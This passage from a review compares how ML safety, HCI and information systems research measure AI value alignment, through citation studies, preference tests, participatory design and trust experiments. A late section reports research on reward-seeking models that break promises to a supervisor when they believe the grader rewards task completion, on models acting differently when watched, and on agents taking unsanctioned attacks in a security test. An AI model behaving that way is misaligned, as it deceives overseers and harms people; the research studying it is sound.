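Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) come closest to a citation count in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They assembled 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half on AI safety. Because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they built that half from an existing collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. They used a language model to check whether each paper referred to the other field, and about 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers did not.

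Most of the remaining papers mentioned the other field only in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored every paper on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By these scores, 95.4% of all the papers were disengaged. Among papers that referred to the other field, 5.5% of those on ethics rejected the safety framing outright, while 0.9% of those on safety rejected the ethics framing. A plain citation count would not distinguish these rejections from endorsements.

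The scores call for some caution because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who checked 272 papers themselves, at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disputed and changed their own where they found the reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent check. Still, a share as large as 95% would probably remain high even if the model had misclassified many papers.

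Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that roughly a third of the few papers that engaged with the other field dealt with moral reasoning, and a similar share with reward models, compared with about a tenth of the remaining papers in each case. Some of the papers that engaged used a safety method, such as a reward model, to work on whose values a system should follow. Others objected that nobody can combine contested values into one target. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the two fields meet most directly in value alignment. If so, researchers who write about alignment may cite across fields more often than the overall figures suggest.

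### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship instead of citations, which they considered too noisy and uncertain a sign of how authors had received each other's work. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords (one of which was "value-sensitive design"), and used a language model to remove papers on other topics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

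Roytburg and Miller classed authors as safety authors if their papers matched only safety keywords, as ethics authors if their papers matched only ethics keywords, and as mixed otherwise. They then dropped authors with a single paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people. Its homophily, the share of collaborations between members of the same group, was 83.1%. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%, which suggests that those authors account for many of the links between groups.

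The overall figure of 83.1% is hard to interpret because it is higher than the figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) alone. The mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, probably explain the difference. The overall figure may leave out links to them, or it may count a link between two of them as a link within a group. The paper doesn't specify which. Either way, the network is less divided than a reader might assume from the overall figure, because half the people in it have used both vocabularies.

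The abstract also claims that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, and the version that Roytburg and Miller published in 2026 repeats this. But the corresponding result in the paper is about authors, not papers. It found that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety authors and ethics authors pass through the best-connected 5% of people.

Nearly all of this dependence on a few individuals arises because a few people co-author with very many others, and almost none of it comes from the division between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random among the authors, the figure was still 86.4%.

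The distance between authors is better evidence of a divide. A safety author and an ethics author had a 16.9% chance of being within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But two ethics authors had an even lower chance, 15.0%, so the apparent gap between the two communities may partly reflect how scattered the ethics authors were. At seven steps, the difference between same-group and mixed pairs was no longer statistically significant.

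Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1% is based on co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers. It does not measure how much ML safety, HCI and IS researchers ignore each other, because the study did not count citations among those three communities. Its 12 conferences did not include CHI, and it covered no IS journals. Roytburg and Miller say that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still have passed between the groups.

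### Two reviews with different maps

Literature reviews provide another kind of evidence, because their authors must decide in advance where relevant work might be. Two reviews of alignment reflect nearly opposite choices.

Shengnan Han and Shahrokh Nikou presented *Artificial intelligence value alignment principles* at an information systems (IS) conference in 2021. To find out what their own discipline had contributed, they searched eight leading IS journals and five AI journals for articles from 2000 to 2020 that contained "human value" or "human values" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search produced 327 articles, and they kept 25 after removing duplicates and articles that did not meet their criteria. They read these in full and found none that treated AI and human values as they did.

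Most of the 25 were about technical problems, but others dealt with value alignment indirectly. A 2003 article on software agents that schedule meetings considered how they interfere with people's ability to decide how much control to keep. A 2013 article in JMIS found that systems for judging credibility could threaten human experts and discourage them from using the technology. Another article examined what "value" meant in writing about the internet of things and found that social, economic and technical meanings were mixed together.

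Han and Nikou's verdict on their discipline is probably right, but their method made it likely that they would find few articles. Few people who write about fairness, privacy or autonomy call them "human values". Han and Nikou also excluded articles mainly about ethics, which they considered important but outside their topic, and this was one of their most common reasons for rejecting an article. Anyone who defines value alignment as Gabriel does, by what a system morally ought to do, would have started with those articles. Han and Nikou did not have room to list all 25 articles they kept, so readers can't easily check their selection.

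Shen and colleagues searched much more widely for the review that led them to define alignment as running both ways between people and AI. They began with 34,213 papers and narrowed these to 2,136 by searching titles and abstracts for keywords such as "alignment", "value", "trust" and "feedback". They then kept the 411 that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers had built human values into AI or how people evaluate whether a system is aligned.

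Shen and colleagues drew their HCI papers from CHI, CSCW, UIST and IUI, their language processing papers from that field's main conferences, and their ML papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. They added papers from the two AI ethics conferences, preprints, and related work they came across. The list has no information systems (IS) journal or conference. Yet they name technology firms and other organisations among the parties with whom AI might align, so what IS researchers study was within their subject.

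They also left out studies of physical robots and self-driving cars, and studies without interaction between people and AI, such as work on several programs learning together. These exclusions kept the project manageable but removed a good deal of ML safety, so the review in effect covers the part of ML most likely to appeal to HCI researchers.

The team's first author coded every paper. Twelve others shared the second reading, divided into an HCI team and a team for language processing and ML, each taking the papers it knew best. This was a sensible way to read technical work accurately, but it meant that even within this team, the second reading of HCI papers was mostly done by HCI people.

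### Counting by hand

The reference lists of four papers already discussed give a rough measure of direct citation between the fields. In the count below, a reference counts as HCI if it appeared at a venue on Chen's list, and as IS if it appeared in an IS journal or at an IS conference. Since ML safety has no such venues, a reference counts as ML safety if its subject is AI safety or alignment, whoever wrote it.

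| Paper | Community | References | On AI safety or alignment | In HCI venues | In IS outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | ML | 26 | own field | 0 | 0 |
| Leike and colleagues | ML | about 180 | own field | 0 | 0 |
| Terry and colleagues (revised version) | HCI | 57 | 14 | own field | 0 |
| Han and Nikou | IS | 24 | 5 | 0 | own field |

The count is only illustrative. It lacks five papers that belong in it, because their complete reference lists were not available: the 2023 survey of AI alignment by Ji and colleagues for ML; the Wikipedia study by Zhu and colleagues and the 2019 WeBuildAI paper by Lee and colleagues for HCI; and the papers by Baird and Maruping and by Saffarizadeh and colleagues for IS. The gaps matter most outside ML, where one short conference paper represents IS and no paper on value-sensitive design is included. Zhu and colleagues set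 out to improve on the usual ML procedure, so their reference list could look quite different.

The two ML papers both cite work from outside ML, so narrow reading alone does not explain their zeros. Leike and colleagues cite a short story by Isaac Asimov, an article on red teams from the *Marine Corps Gazette* and a 1938 economics paper on consumer behaviour, but nothing from CHI. Besides Kerr's article on rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Jensen and Meckling's theory of the firm and a survey by Robert Gibbons of incentives in organisations. They drew more on business-school research than on HCI, and drew on it directly rather than through IS.

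They also warn that wrong assumptions about how users behave are notorious for exposing bugs. HCI researchers would agree, but the source they cite is a general computing magazine's article investigating the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses.

Some blanks are unavoidable, since nobody in 2016 could have cited Baird and Maruping's 2021 article. But Friedman, Kahn and Borning's chapter had been out for ten years by then. Plenty of HCI research on how people and software share control was at least that old, including a 1999 CHI paper by Eric Horvitz that Terry and colleagues cite.

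In HCI, Terry and colleagues cite more works on AI safety and alignment (14) than papers from HCI venues (13), although the second count excludes HCI books and essays. They took the word "alignment" from ML, and they cite Leike and colleagues, Christiano's blog post and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. They cite nothing on value-sensitive design, a part of HCI that had worked on values for thirty years. This omission may help to explain why their account of alignment leaves out indirect stakeholders.

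They don't cite the cooperative game either, though it is the ML definition with the most to say about interaction.

**IS.** Han and Nikou's five references on alignment are Russell's *Human Compatible*, Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, Gabriel's 2020 article, a paper by the philosopher Margit Sutrop and a report by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The first two are books for general readers, and none of the five presents a method for training a system. If the table counted only technical ML papers, the 5 would be another 0.

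An idea can change when researchers in another field cite it. Han and Nikou take their principles of alignment from Russell's book, where the third principle is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about what people prefer. They present it as a demand on people, who "must learn to be better persons" if machines are to learn from them. This turns guidance for engineers on where to get their data into a moral duty for users. A citation index would show that an IS paper had cited an AI researcher, but not that the principle had changed.

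Their list also omits value-sensitive design. This is the most surprising blank in the table, because they end by asking researchers to find out which values are critical in designing and using AI, and how to rank them for different user groups in different cultures. Friedman and her colleagues had been working on such questions for computer systems in general since before the period that Han and Nikou searched.

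In this small sample, HCI and IS papers cite writing on AI safety, but none of that writing cites HCI or IS. Other work already discussed draws on research in other directions. Gabriel and Ghazavi quote Friedman and Hendry's definition of a value in a chapter on AI safety, and Yetim brought critical IS research into value-sensitive design. Some citations show less exchange between fields than they appear to. Shen and colleagues quote a definition of alignment from Terry and colleagues, whose revised paper cites Shen and colleagues, but Michael Terry is an author of both papers.

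Shared references connect the four papers a little more closely. The two ML papers share five references, including Wiener's article. Terry and colleagues also share five with Leike and colleagues, but only one with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Han and Nikou share none with either ML paper, partly because most of the alignment work they cite came out in 2019 or 2020.

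They do cite two of the same sources as Terry and colleagues, Christian's book and Gabriel's article. Shen and colleagues also rely on Gabriel, for their list of what AI might align with. The HCI and IS researchers in this sample did not cite each other, but both groups cited the philosopher Gabriel.

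## What each community measured

The three communities accepted different evidence that a system was aligned. Machine learning researchers mostly judged a model's output. HCI researchers looked at how people had taken part in building a system, or compared people's answers to a values questionnaire with a model's answers. Information systems researchers asked people whether they trusted a system and would follow its advice.

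These are measures of behaviour, process and belief. A restaurant inspector could similarly test the food, watch the cooks, or ask the diners whether they trust the kitchen. Careful cooks make safe food more likely, and diners are often right, but people sometimes get food poisoning in restaurants they trust.

### Which answer the labellers preferred

OpenAI's 2022 tests of InstructGPT, a model now several generations old, show the ML approach clearly. OpenAI took prompts from customers who had supplied no training data and gave them to InstructGPT and to GPT-3, the model from which it had built InstructGPT. Labellers from a team of 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had chosen with a screening test, then compared the answers. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points).

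That figure depends on what InstructGPT is compared with. When Ouyang and colleagues added examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions, InstructGPT's rate fell to 71%, though InstructGPT itself had not changed. A poor answer can still be preferred to a worse one, so neither number is the share of answers that matched anyone's intentions.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training on people's judgements did more to please the labellers than making the model a hundred times larger.

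*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports narrower tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Such bias shows up only across many answers, so a labeller comparing a few would rarely notice it.

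Labellers whose choices played no part in training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the labellers whose choices did, so the model had not merely learned its trainers' quirks. Ouyang and colleagues still describe it as aligned with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly. They wanted further tests with wider groups of users and with prompts on which people disagree about the right response. Their main measure covers only behaviour that a labeller can see and judge.

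### How 94 papers treated values

Other researchers were often less explicit about whose values they had measured. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review led from Google Research, started from four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT. The reviewers collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. They then answered 13 questions about each paper.

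| What the papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use preferences in place of values | 82% |
| Base values on principles | 9% |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Do not refer to a specific group whose values the AI should follow | 91% |
| Train or define the system by maximising utility, a single score | 87% |

This is partly due to how the sample was built. Three of the four starting papers train models on human preferences, so papers that cite them were likely to do the same. A sample built from citations of Gabriel's 2020 article would probably contain more principles.

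Two of the five reviewers read each paper. Their reported average agreement is around 85%, but the 15 figures in the reliability table average about 70%. On preferences versus principles, they agreed 85.5% of the time, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.47. On whether a paper defined values, they agreed 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.22, because two readers who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. On whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, they agreed barely half the time. The reviewers later discussed some of their disagreements, so the final answers may be more reliable than these figures suggest. Still, the finding about preferences looks more reliable than the finding about missing definitions.

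Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people rated a model's answers. The number was usually below 100, though one paper had 13,000 raters. The review also says that 77% of the papers with human raters left the number out, which cannot be right. Even if all 94 papers had used human raters, only 65 of them, or 69%, would have left it out.

An ML researcher could defend the missing definitions. If a paper describes exactly what the labellers saw and which answer they chose, another team can repeat the test without agreeing on what a value is. One paper in the sample explicitly assumes that a superhuman research model can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling the hard philosophical questions. Dividing the work this way is reasonable as long as nobody treats a preference score as a measure of values. According to *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li,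 2026), people commonly assume that a machine aligned with preferences is thereby aligned with values.

In many of the 94 papers, researchers used another language model as the rater. They said that people are expensive and slow, and some considered people an unreliable source of information about their own preferences. A few projects used no human input even to choose the criteria, and some used simulated people. The reviewers call this "alignment without humans".

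An AI judge can be useful if researchers check a sample of its verdicts against people's. Without that check, a high score shows only that one model produces what another model rates highly. The score still measures behaviour, but it may not reflect anyone's values.

Other work from 2025 tried to measure the values of the models themselves. Mazeika and others, quoted in the review, reported that recent language models have broad and coherent value systems, which fit utility theory more closely as the models become more capable. The reviewers ask whether this should surprise anyone, since developers train models with methods based on that theory. Huang and others looked for values in the priorities that steer a model's outputs, rather than treating values as abstract entities.

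By 2026 models were doing long tasks as agents, which made a labeller's choice between two answers even weaker evidence of alignment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might have done well in such a comparison. Pachocki worries about how models act when they believe nobody is watching, and researchers can learn little about that from polite replies to ordinary prompts.

### Sharing out donated food

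HCI researchers have tried to build people's priorities into a system from the start. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer the charity surplus food, its dispatchers choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

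The charity wanted to use an algorithm, so it had to decide how far a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need. Lee and colleagues put this question to 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get the food. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the time since they last received a donation. A program then found the factor weights that best predicted each participant's choices. The mathematics is close to that of a reward model, except that each person gets a separate model. Participants could also write a rule by hand that gave points for each factor.

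Of the 15 people who completed all the sessions, ten chose the learned model as the one that represented them better, and five chose their own rule. For the 14 people with test results, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of choices on 50 new pairs, compared with 78% for the handwritten rules.

One participant from a recipient organisation chose his own rule over the learned model, even though the rule predicted only 76% of his pairwise choices and the model predicted 90%. He distrusted those choices because he thought a policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions. An ML researcher would normally count his rule as the worse model of him, but he could reply that his choices were wrong where they differed from the rule.

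How Lee and colleagues asked about priorities also affected the answers. One staff member found that comparing pairs made her think about daily problems such as travel time, while writing a rule made her think about poverty and income. She eventually chose the learned model, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. A Borda count then combines the rankings. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0, and the option with the highest total wins. The participants thought that some groups should count for more, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each member of staff had about 15% of the votes, and each donor had less than 2%. The tool shows a dispatcher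 the twelve best options, and the dispatcher decides.

*WeBuildAI* tests the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compares its choices with what staff had actually done.

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality (0 = equal shares, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
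| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The inequality figures are weaker evidence than they look, because picking recipients at random gave an even lower score, 32. Almost any method that departed from the dispatchers' habits would have spread the food more widely. The poverty figures are stronger evidence, because the algorithm favoured poorer areas, as the participants had wanted, while the dispatchers' choices roughly followed the general mix of recipients, as random choices would.

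The test did not include an algorithm that engineers had designed alone using the same eight factors, so participation may have improved how people felt about the process more than how the food was distributed. The simulation also included only some of the dispatchers' constraints, such as opening hours. A real volunteer might decline a long drive that the algorithm had counted as completed.

The participants thought the process was fair. All of them said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity. But one volunteer lost some trust in the charity after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She still considered the algorithm fair. A donor thought it was fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers, so his opinion doesn't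 show much about the algorithm.

Lee and colleagues measured process, simulated behaviour and belief, though the process sets their study apart. They did not include the people who eat the food. For privacy reasons, the charity had no contact details for them, and earlier interviews suggested they knew little about how the food reached them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

### Asking people and models the same questions

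*A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) introduced a questionnaire called ValueCompass. Its 49 statements about what AI should do are based on values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and others that came up in alignment papers, such as customization and interpretability. Respondents rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or mark it as irrelevant.

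Seventy-two people recruited online each answered questions about two of four situations: a writing assistant, software that monitors pupils' attention, a system for housing assistance, and a medical one. Five language models then answered the same questions about all four. The researchers told each model to act as an assistant to women or men in a particular region, which produced eight versions of each model.

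On average, people and models both agreed with 38 of the 49 statements. Across all the situations, the correlation between people's average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.83, where 1 means the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. It was 0.81 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.57 for Mistral and Llama 3, and 0.50 for Phi-3, a small model meant for phones and similar devices. People had stronger opinions than the models, with "strongly agree" as their most common response for 28 statements, compared with only five for the models.

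The study also reports no significant difference between people's average rating (0.59) and models' average rating (0.60). Similar averages are weak evidence of alignment. If people gave honesty 2 and wealth −2, and a model did the reverse, both averages would be 0.

Shen and colleagues were most concerned that models agreed with "Choose Own Goals", which people largely rejected, because they saw a risk that AI might escape human control. But the statement behind this label was that AI should "make independent decisions", which a model could interpret as a call for unbiased judgement. The same models disagreed with the statement that AI should operate without human control. People disagreed with "A World at Peace", but the statement they read was that AI should "participate in democracy and embrace diversity", and most people who object to AI taking part in democracy probably still favour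 peace.

A later version of the study, *ValueCompass*, surveyed 112 people in seven countries, used 56 values and tested newer models. It reported a different main finding, that people often endorsed "National Security" while the models largely rejected it. The statement for this value had changed from AI keeping people free from danger to AI protecting a nation from its enemies, which a medical assistant would not normally be expected to do.

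The later version also seems more pessimistic, because its best model had an alignment rate of only 0.529. This rate is an F1 score, which measures the overlap between two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers coded "disagree" as 1 and "agree" as 0, so by the usual convention the score depends on the values that people and models reject. A low score is therefore compatible with a good deal of agreement. If people and a model each reject 10 of the 56 values, and 5 of those are the same, they agree about 46 values, or 82%, but the F1 score is 0.5.

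ValueCompass measures what people believe AI in general ought to do. In models, it measures a very limited kind of behaviour, choosing a number on a form, so a model that rates honesty highly may still mislead a patient. Li's brief opens with a related warning from Khan and others that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture of language models' cultural alignment.

### Trust as the result

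Researchers in the studies above try to measure alignment, but in the two IS studies it is closer to a cause. The IS researchers vary how a system relates to its maker or owner, then measure how people react.

Saffarizadeh and colleagues ran four randomised experiments on whether people who trust an AI system's creator also trust the system. They examined three attributes of the system: *creator-based steerability* (whether its creator can direct what it does), *user-based steerability* (whether its user can), and *autonomy* (whether it acts independently). Creator-based steerability strengthened the link between trust in the creator and trust in the system, while the other two attributes weakened it.

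A developer's close control over a system can raise or lower people's trust in it, depending on how much they trust the developer. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale of 1 to 7, that one person trusts a developer at 6 and another at 2. Their trust in the system might be 5.5 and 2.5 if the developer can steer it closely, but 4.5 and 3.5 if users steer it. Showing that it is in control therefore helps a respected company, but a distrusted one does better to give users control.

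These reactions make sense because a maker's reputation is better evidence about a system the maker controls than about one that acts independently. Saffarizadeh and colleagues conclude that developers should consider whose goals and values a system should be aligned with, and stop assuming that one kind of alignment suits everyone. But they measured people's beliefs, and a developer could earn trust in a steerable system and then steer it against its users.

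Organisations also trust a system because they trust its creator. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed, without independent evaluation, that its training method made them value-aligned. The review cites earlier work by one of its co-authors for this.

Ghasemaghaei had 349 employees read about a hiring decision and varied whether an AI system's recommendation agreed with the company's stated policy or contradicted it. A contradiction made them more likely to perceive a breach of the *psychological contract*, the unwritten obligations that employees believe their employer has to them. This lowered their trust in the AI's integrity and made them less willing to rely on its recommendation.

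Employees who found the AI easier to understand were more likely to rely on it once they trusted it, but they also reacted more strongly to a perceived breach. Some employees read a company policy that put performance first, and others read one that stressed diversity and inclusion. The backlash was worse when the AI contradicted a policy that put more emphasis on values.

Less reliance may be the right outcome here, because employees who ignore a tool that breaks an equal-opportunities policy are protecting applicants. The measure doesn't distinguish this from a case in which the policy is bad and the tool's advice is better. It also records reactions to a scenario, and recruiters who used the tool for months might stop noticing that it conflicts with the policy.

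Unlike many researchers, Ghasemaghaei distinguishes trust from reliance. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review that also covers HCI and information systems, criticises software engineering research for equating trust with the likelihood of accepting what an assistant produces. A programmer in a hurry may accept code she doesn't trust, or she may reject code that doesn't suit the project even though she trusts the tool that produced it.

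### One hiring program, three tests

The hiring program from earlier sections could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a company can buy three versions of the program, which each rank applicants and write a short reason for every ranking. In the behaviour test, hired labellers compare each version's output with the old program's, and a version passes if they prefer its output at least 60% of the time.

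The process test follows *WeBuildAI*. Recruiters, managers and past applicants build models of their own priorities, and a Borda count combines the models' rankings. A version of the program passes if it picks the same applicant as the group in at least 80% of new pairs. For the belief test, recruiters rate their trust in the program's integrity from 1 to 7, and a version passes if the average is at least 5.

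| Version | Labellers prefer it to the old program | Matches the group's choice | Recruiters' trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **85%** | 58% | 3.4 |
| B | 44% | **88%** | 3.9 |
| C | 47% | 55% | **6.1** |

*Invented numbers; passes are in bold.*

Version A writes clear, sensible reasons, and the labellers like them. But it marks people down for employment gaps, which the group had agreed to ignore. The company's published policy welcomes people returning from a career break, so the recruiters can see that the program contradicts it. Their trust falls, as in Ghasemaghaei's scenario.

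The developers of version B used the group's priorities, so it ignores career gaps and gives credit for recent training. The labellers, who know nothing of the workshops, prefer shortlists full of famous employers, so they choose the old program more often. Most recruiters didn't attend the workshops either. They know only that the developer, which controls the program closely, was in the news for losing customers' data, and they distrust the program because they distrust the developer.

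Version C comes from a company that the recruiters admire, and they know that the company can correct the program at any time. Each ranking includes a quote from the equal-opportunities policy. The rankings are poor, and older applicants end up near the bottom, but a recruiter who sees ten names a day cannot easily notice either problem.

The result of the process test can also depend on whom the company includes in the group. Suppose recruiters have 40 votes, managers 35 and past applicants 25, and each vote gives two points to the first choice and one to the second. The recruiters rank Asha first, Ben second and Carol third. The managers prefer Ben, then Asha, then Carol, and the past applicants prefer Carol, then Ben, then Asha. Asha gets 40 × 2 + 35 × 1 = 115 points, Ben gets 40 × 1 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 135, and Carol gets 25 × 2 = 50, so Ben wins. Without the past applicants, Ben has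 only 110 points and Asha wins, so a program that picked Asha would match the group's choice.

Setting the pass marks involves similar choices. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. A rate of 60% might be enough for the labellers, who lose nothing if the program is wrong. An applicant it wrongly rejects would want a higher mark, and the company would have to pay for the extra testing.

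Better behaviour tests would catch some of these failures. Researchers could give each version pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, then count how often the ranking changes. This would expose version C without asking for anyone's opinion. But someone would have to suspect a problem with age first, and the recruiters, who are best placed to suspect one, trust the program.

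## What each community missed about the others' problems

Researchers can study a problem without citing the field with the most expertise in it, so a reference list alone can't show that a community overlooked the problem. Showing that takes a review of the community's work or the papers themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite nothing from an HCI venue, yet their cooperative game is about a person teaching a machine what she wants. Terry and colleagues, however, omit both citations to value-sensitive design and the subject of indirect stakeholders. Judged by the reviews and papers, some familiar complaints about the three communities are too strong.

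### Systems that work for the score

The vacuum robot that dumps dirt in order to clean it up again is easy to catch, because someone can look at the floor. It is harder to notice when a language model does something similar. The model may learn that an automated grader scores its answers, work out what the grader probably rewards, and supply that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this "reward-seeking". A reward-seeking model behaves exactly like an aligned one unless it believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intended.

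Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, created such conflicts by changing what models believed. Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants would be a poor test, because the model might not believe it or might realise it was being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

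They therefore had a language model write thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and training manuals, and trained two copies of the model under study on different sets of them. In the first set, the grader preferred one habit and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second set swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party rewards and left out how AI models behave, so that neither copy could simply imitate an example.

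The researchers added the second party after a problem in early trials, where they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read in its documents that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. A model that thinks the grader and the leadership disagree cannot explain away its choice this way.

Most of the tests used trivial habits, such as choosing single or double quotation marks in code. One concerned honesty, giving the model a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two snapshots from the training of o3, an older OpenAI model.

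| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Later snapshot | 87% | 9% |

For the coding habits they report the gap between the two copies in log-odds, because a habit already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points. The log-odds of a rate *p* are:

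logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For the promises, this gap is logit(0.87) − logit(0.09), or about 4.2, for the later snapshot and about 0.75 for the earlier one. The later model's honesty depended far more on its estimate of what the grader preferred.

These figures come from snapshots taken during capability training, before any safety training, so they don't describe a product that anyone could use. The tests also cover only coding tasks. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the earlier snapshot break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The gap between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The researchers also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

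A design workshop would probably not detect this problem. If participants had said honesty mattered most and the designers had then shown them the later snapshot with the second set of documents, they would have seen a model that kept its promise 91% of the time. A survey of trust would have missed the problem too, since respondents would have had good reason to trust the model.

Some failures appear only when a model can act. In a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. An October post on AISI's *Blog* (2026) examines why one model pursued an attack that nobody had sanctioned. The test was deliberately permissive, with some safety filters off, so the incident is little evidence of how often this would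 happen in ordinary use. But a model answering a questionnaire like ValueCompass only rates statements, so it has no opportunity to act in this way.

Value-sensitive design, an HCI method, includes an investigation of the technology itself, but some HCI researchers worried that projects were skipping it. Gerdes and Frandsen (2023) reviewed studies that used the method from 1996 to 2023, in a paper whose title, as listed on PhilPeople, ends with "what happened to the technical investigations?" Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) had published an earlier review, *Twenty years of value sensitive design*. Of the 219 papers they could read, 106 applied none of the method's three investigations and 63 only discussed what various values mean. Seventeen developed technology using all three. In 11 of those, the researchers matched values to features of existing technology, such as encryption for security,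 and relied mostly on their own background knowledge.

This complaint has less support in studies of AI. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies that applied the method to AI systems and found that 21 carried out all three investigations. They cite Gerdes and Frandsen's finding of neglect but could not confirm it for these studies. However, only one of the 37 reported repeating any stage, and only one mentioned generative AI. Cociancig and Heuer also excluded studies that adapted the method. They name Zhu and colleagues and Umbrello and van de Poel among the researchers who have adapted it, so their sample may lack some of the work best suited to systems that learn.

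Even a complete technical investigation might not expose a reward-seeking model. In most of the AI studies, this investigation consisted of translating values into design requirements, usually without a set procedure. One study in the review notes that "usually more than one translation is possible". Developers can check whether a system meets the resulting requirements, such as a rule that it must indicate when it is unsure. If they then train the model against that check, a reward-seeking model will learn to pass it.

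Umbrello and van de Poel foresaw part of this when they recommended monitoring learning systems while they are in use. But monitoring would catch a model only if it behaved differently while someone was watching its output or misjudged what the monitor wanted.

The trust studies in IS research miss the same problem as the workshops, and so does Baird and Maruping's framework, in which the outcome of one task informs the delegator's next appraisal. A reward-seeking assistant would do well whenever it recognised that it was being appraised. Organisations have a partial answer, since requiring a second signature on each payment could restrain an AI agent as well as an accountant. But this doesn't reveal whether the agent is aligned, and it helps only with actions for which somebody thought to require a second signature.

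Højmark and colleagues' experiment also has limits from an HCI point of view. It contrasts the grader with OpenAI's leadership, the worldwide community of developers who use AI to write code, and EU law. The researchers included the law as a control because they expected it to be least relevant when a model writes code. That is sensible in a study of quotation marks, but the law is the only one of the four that could represent people who neither build nor use the system.

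### Feedback comes from somewhere

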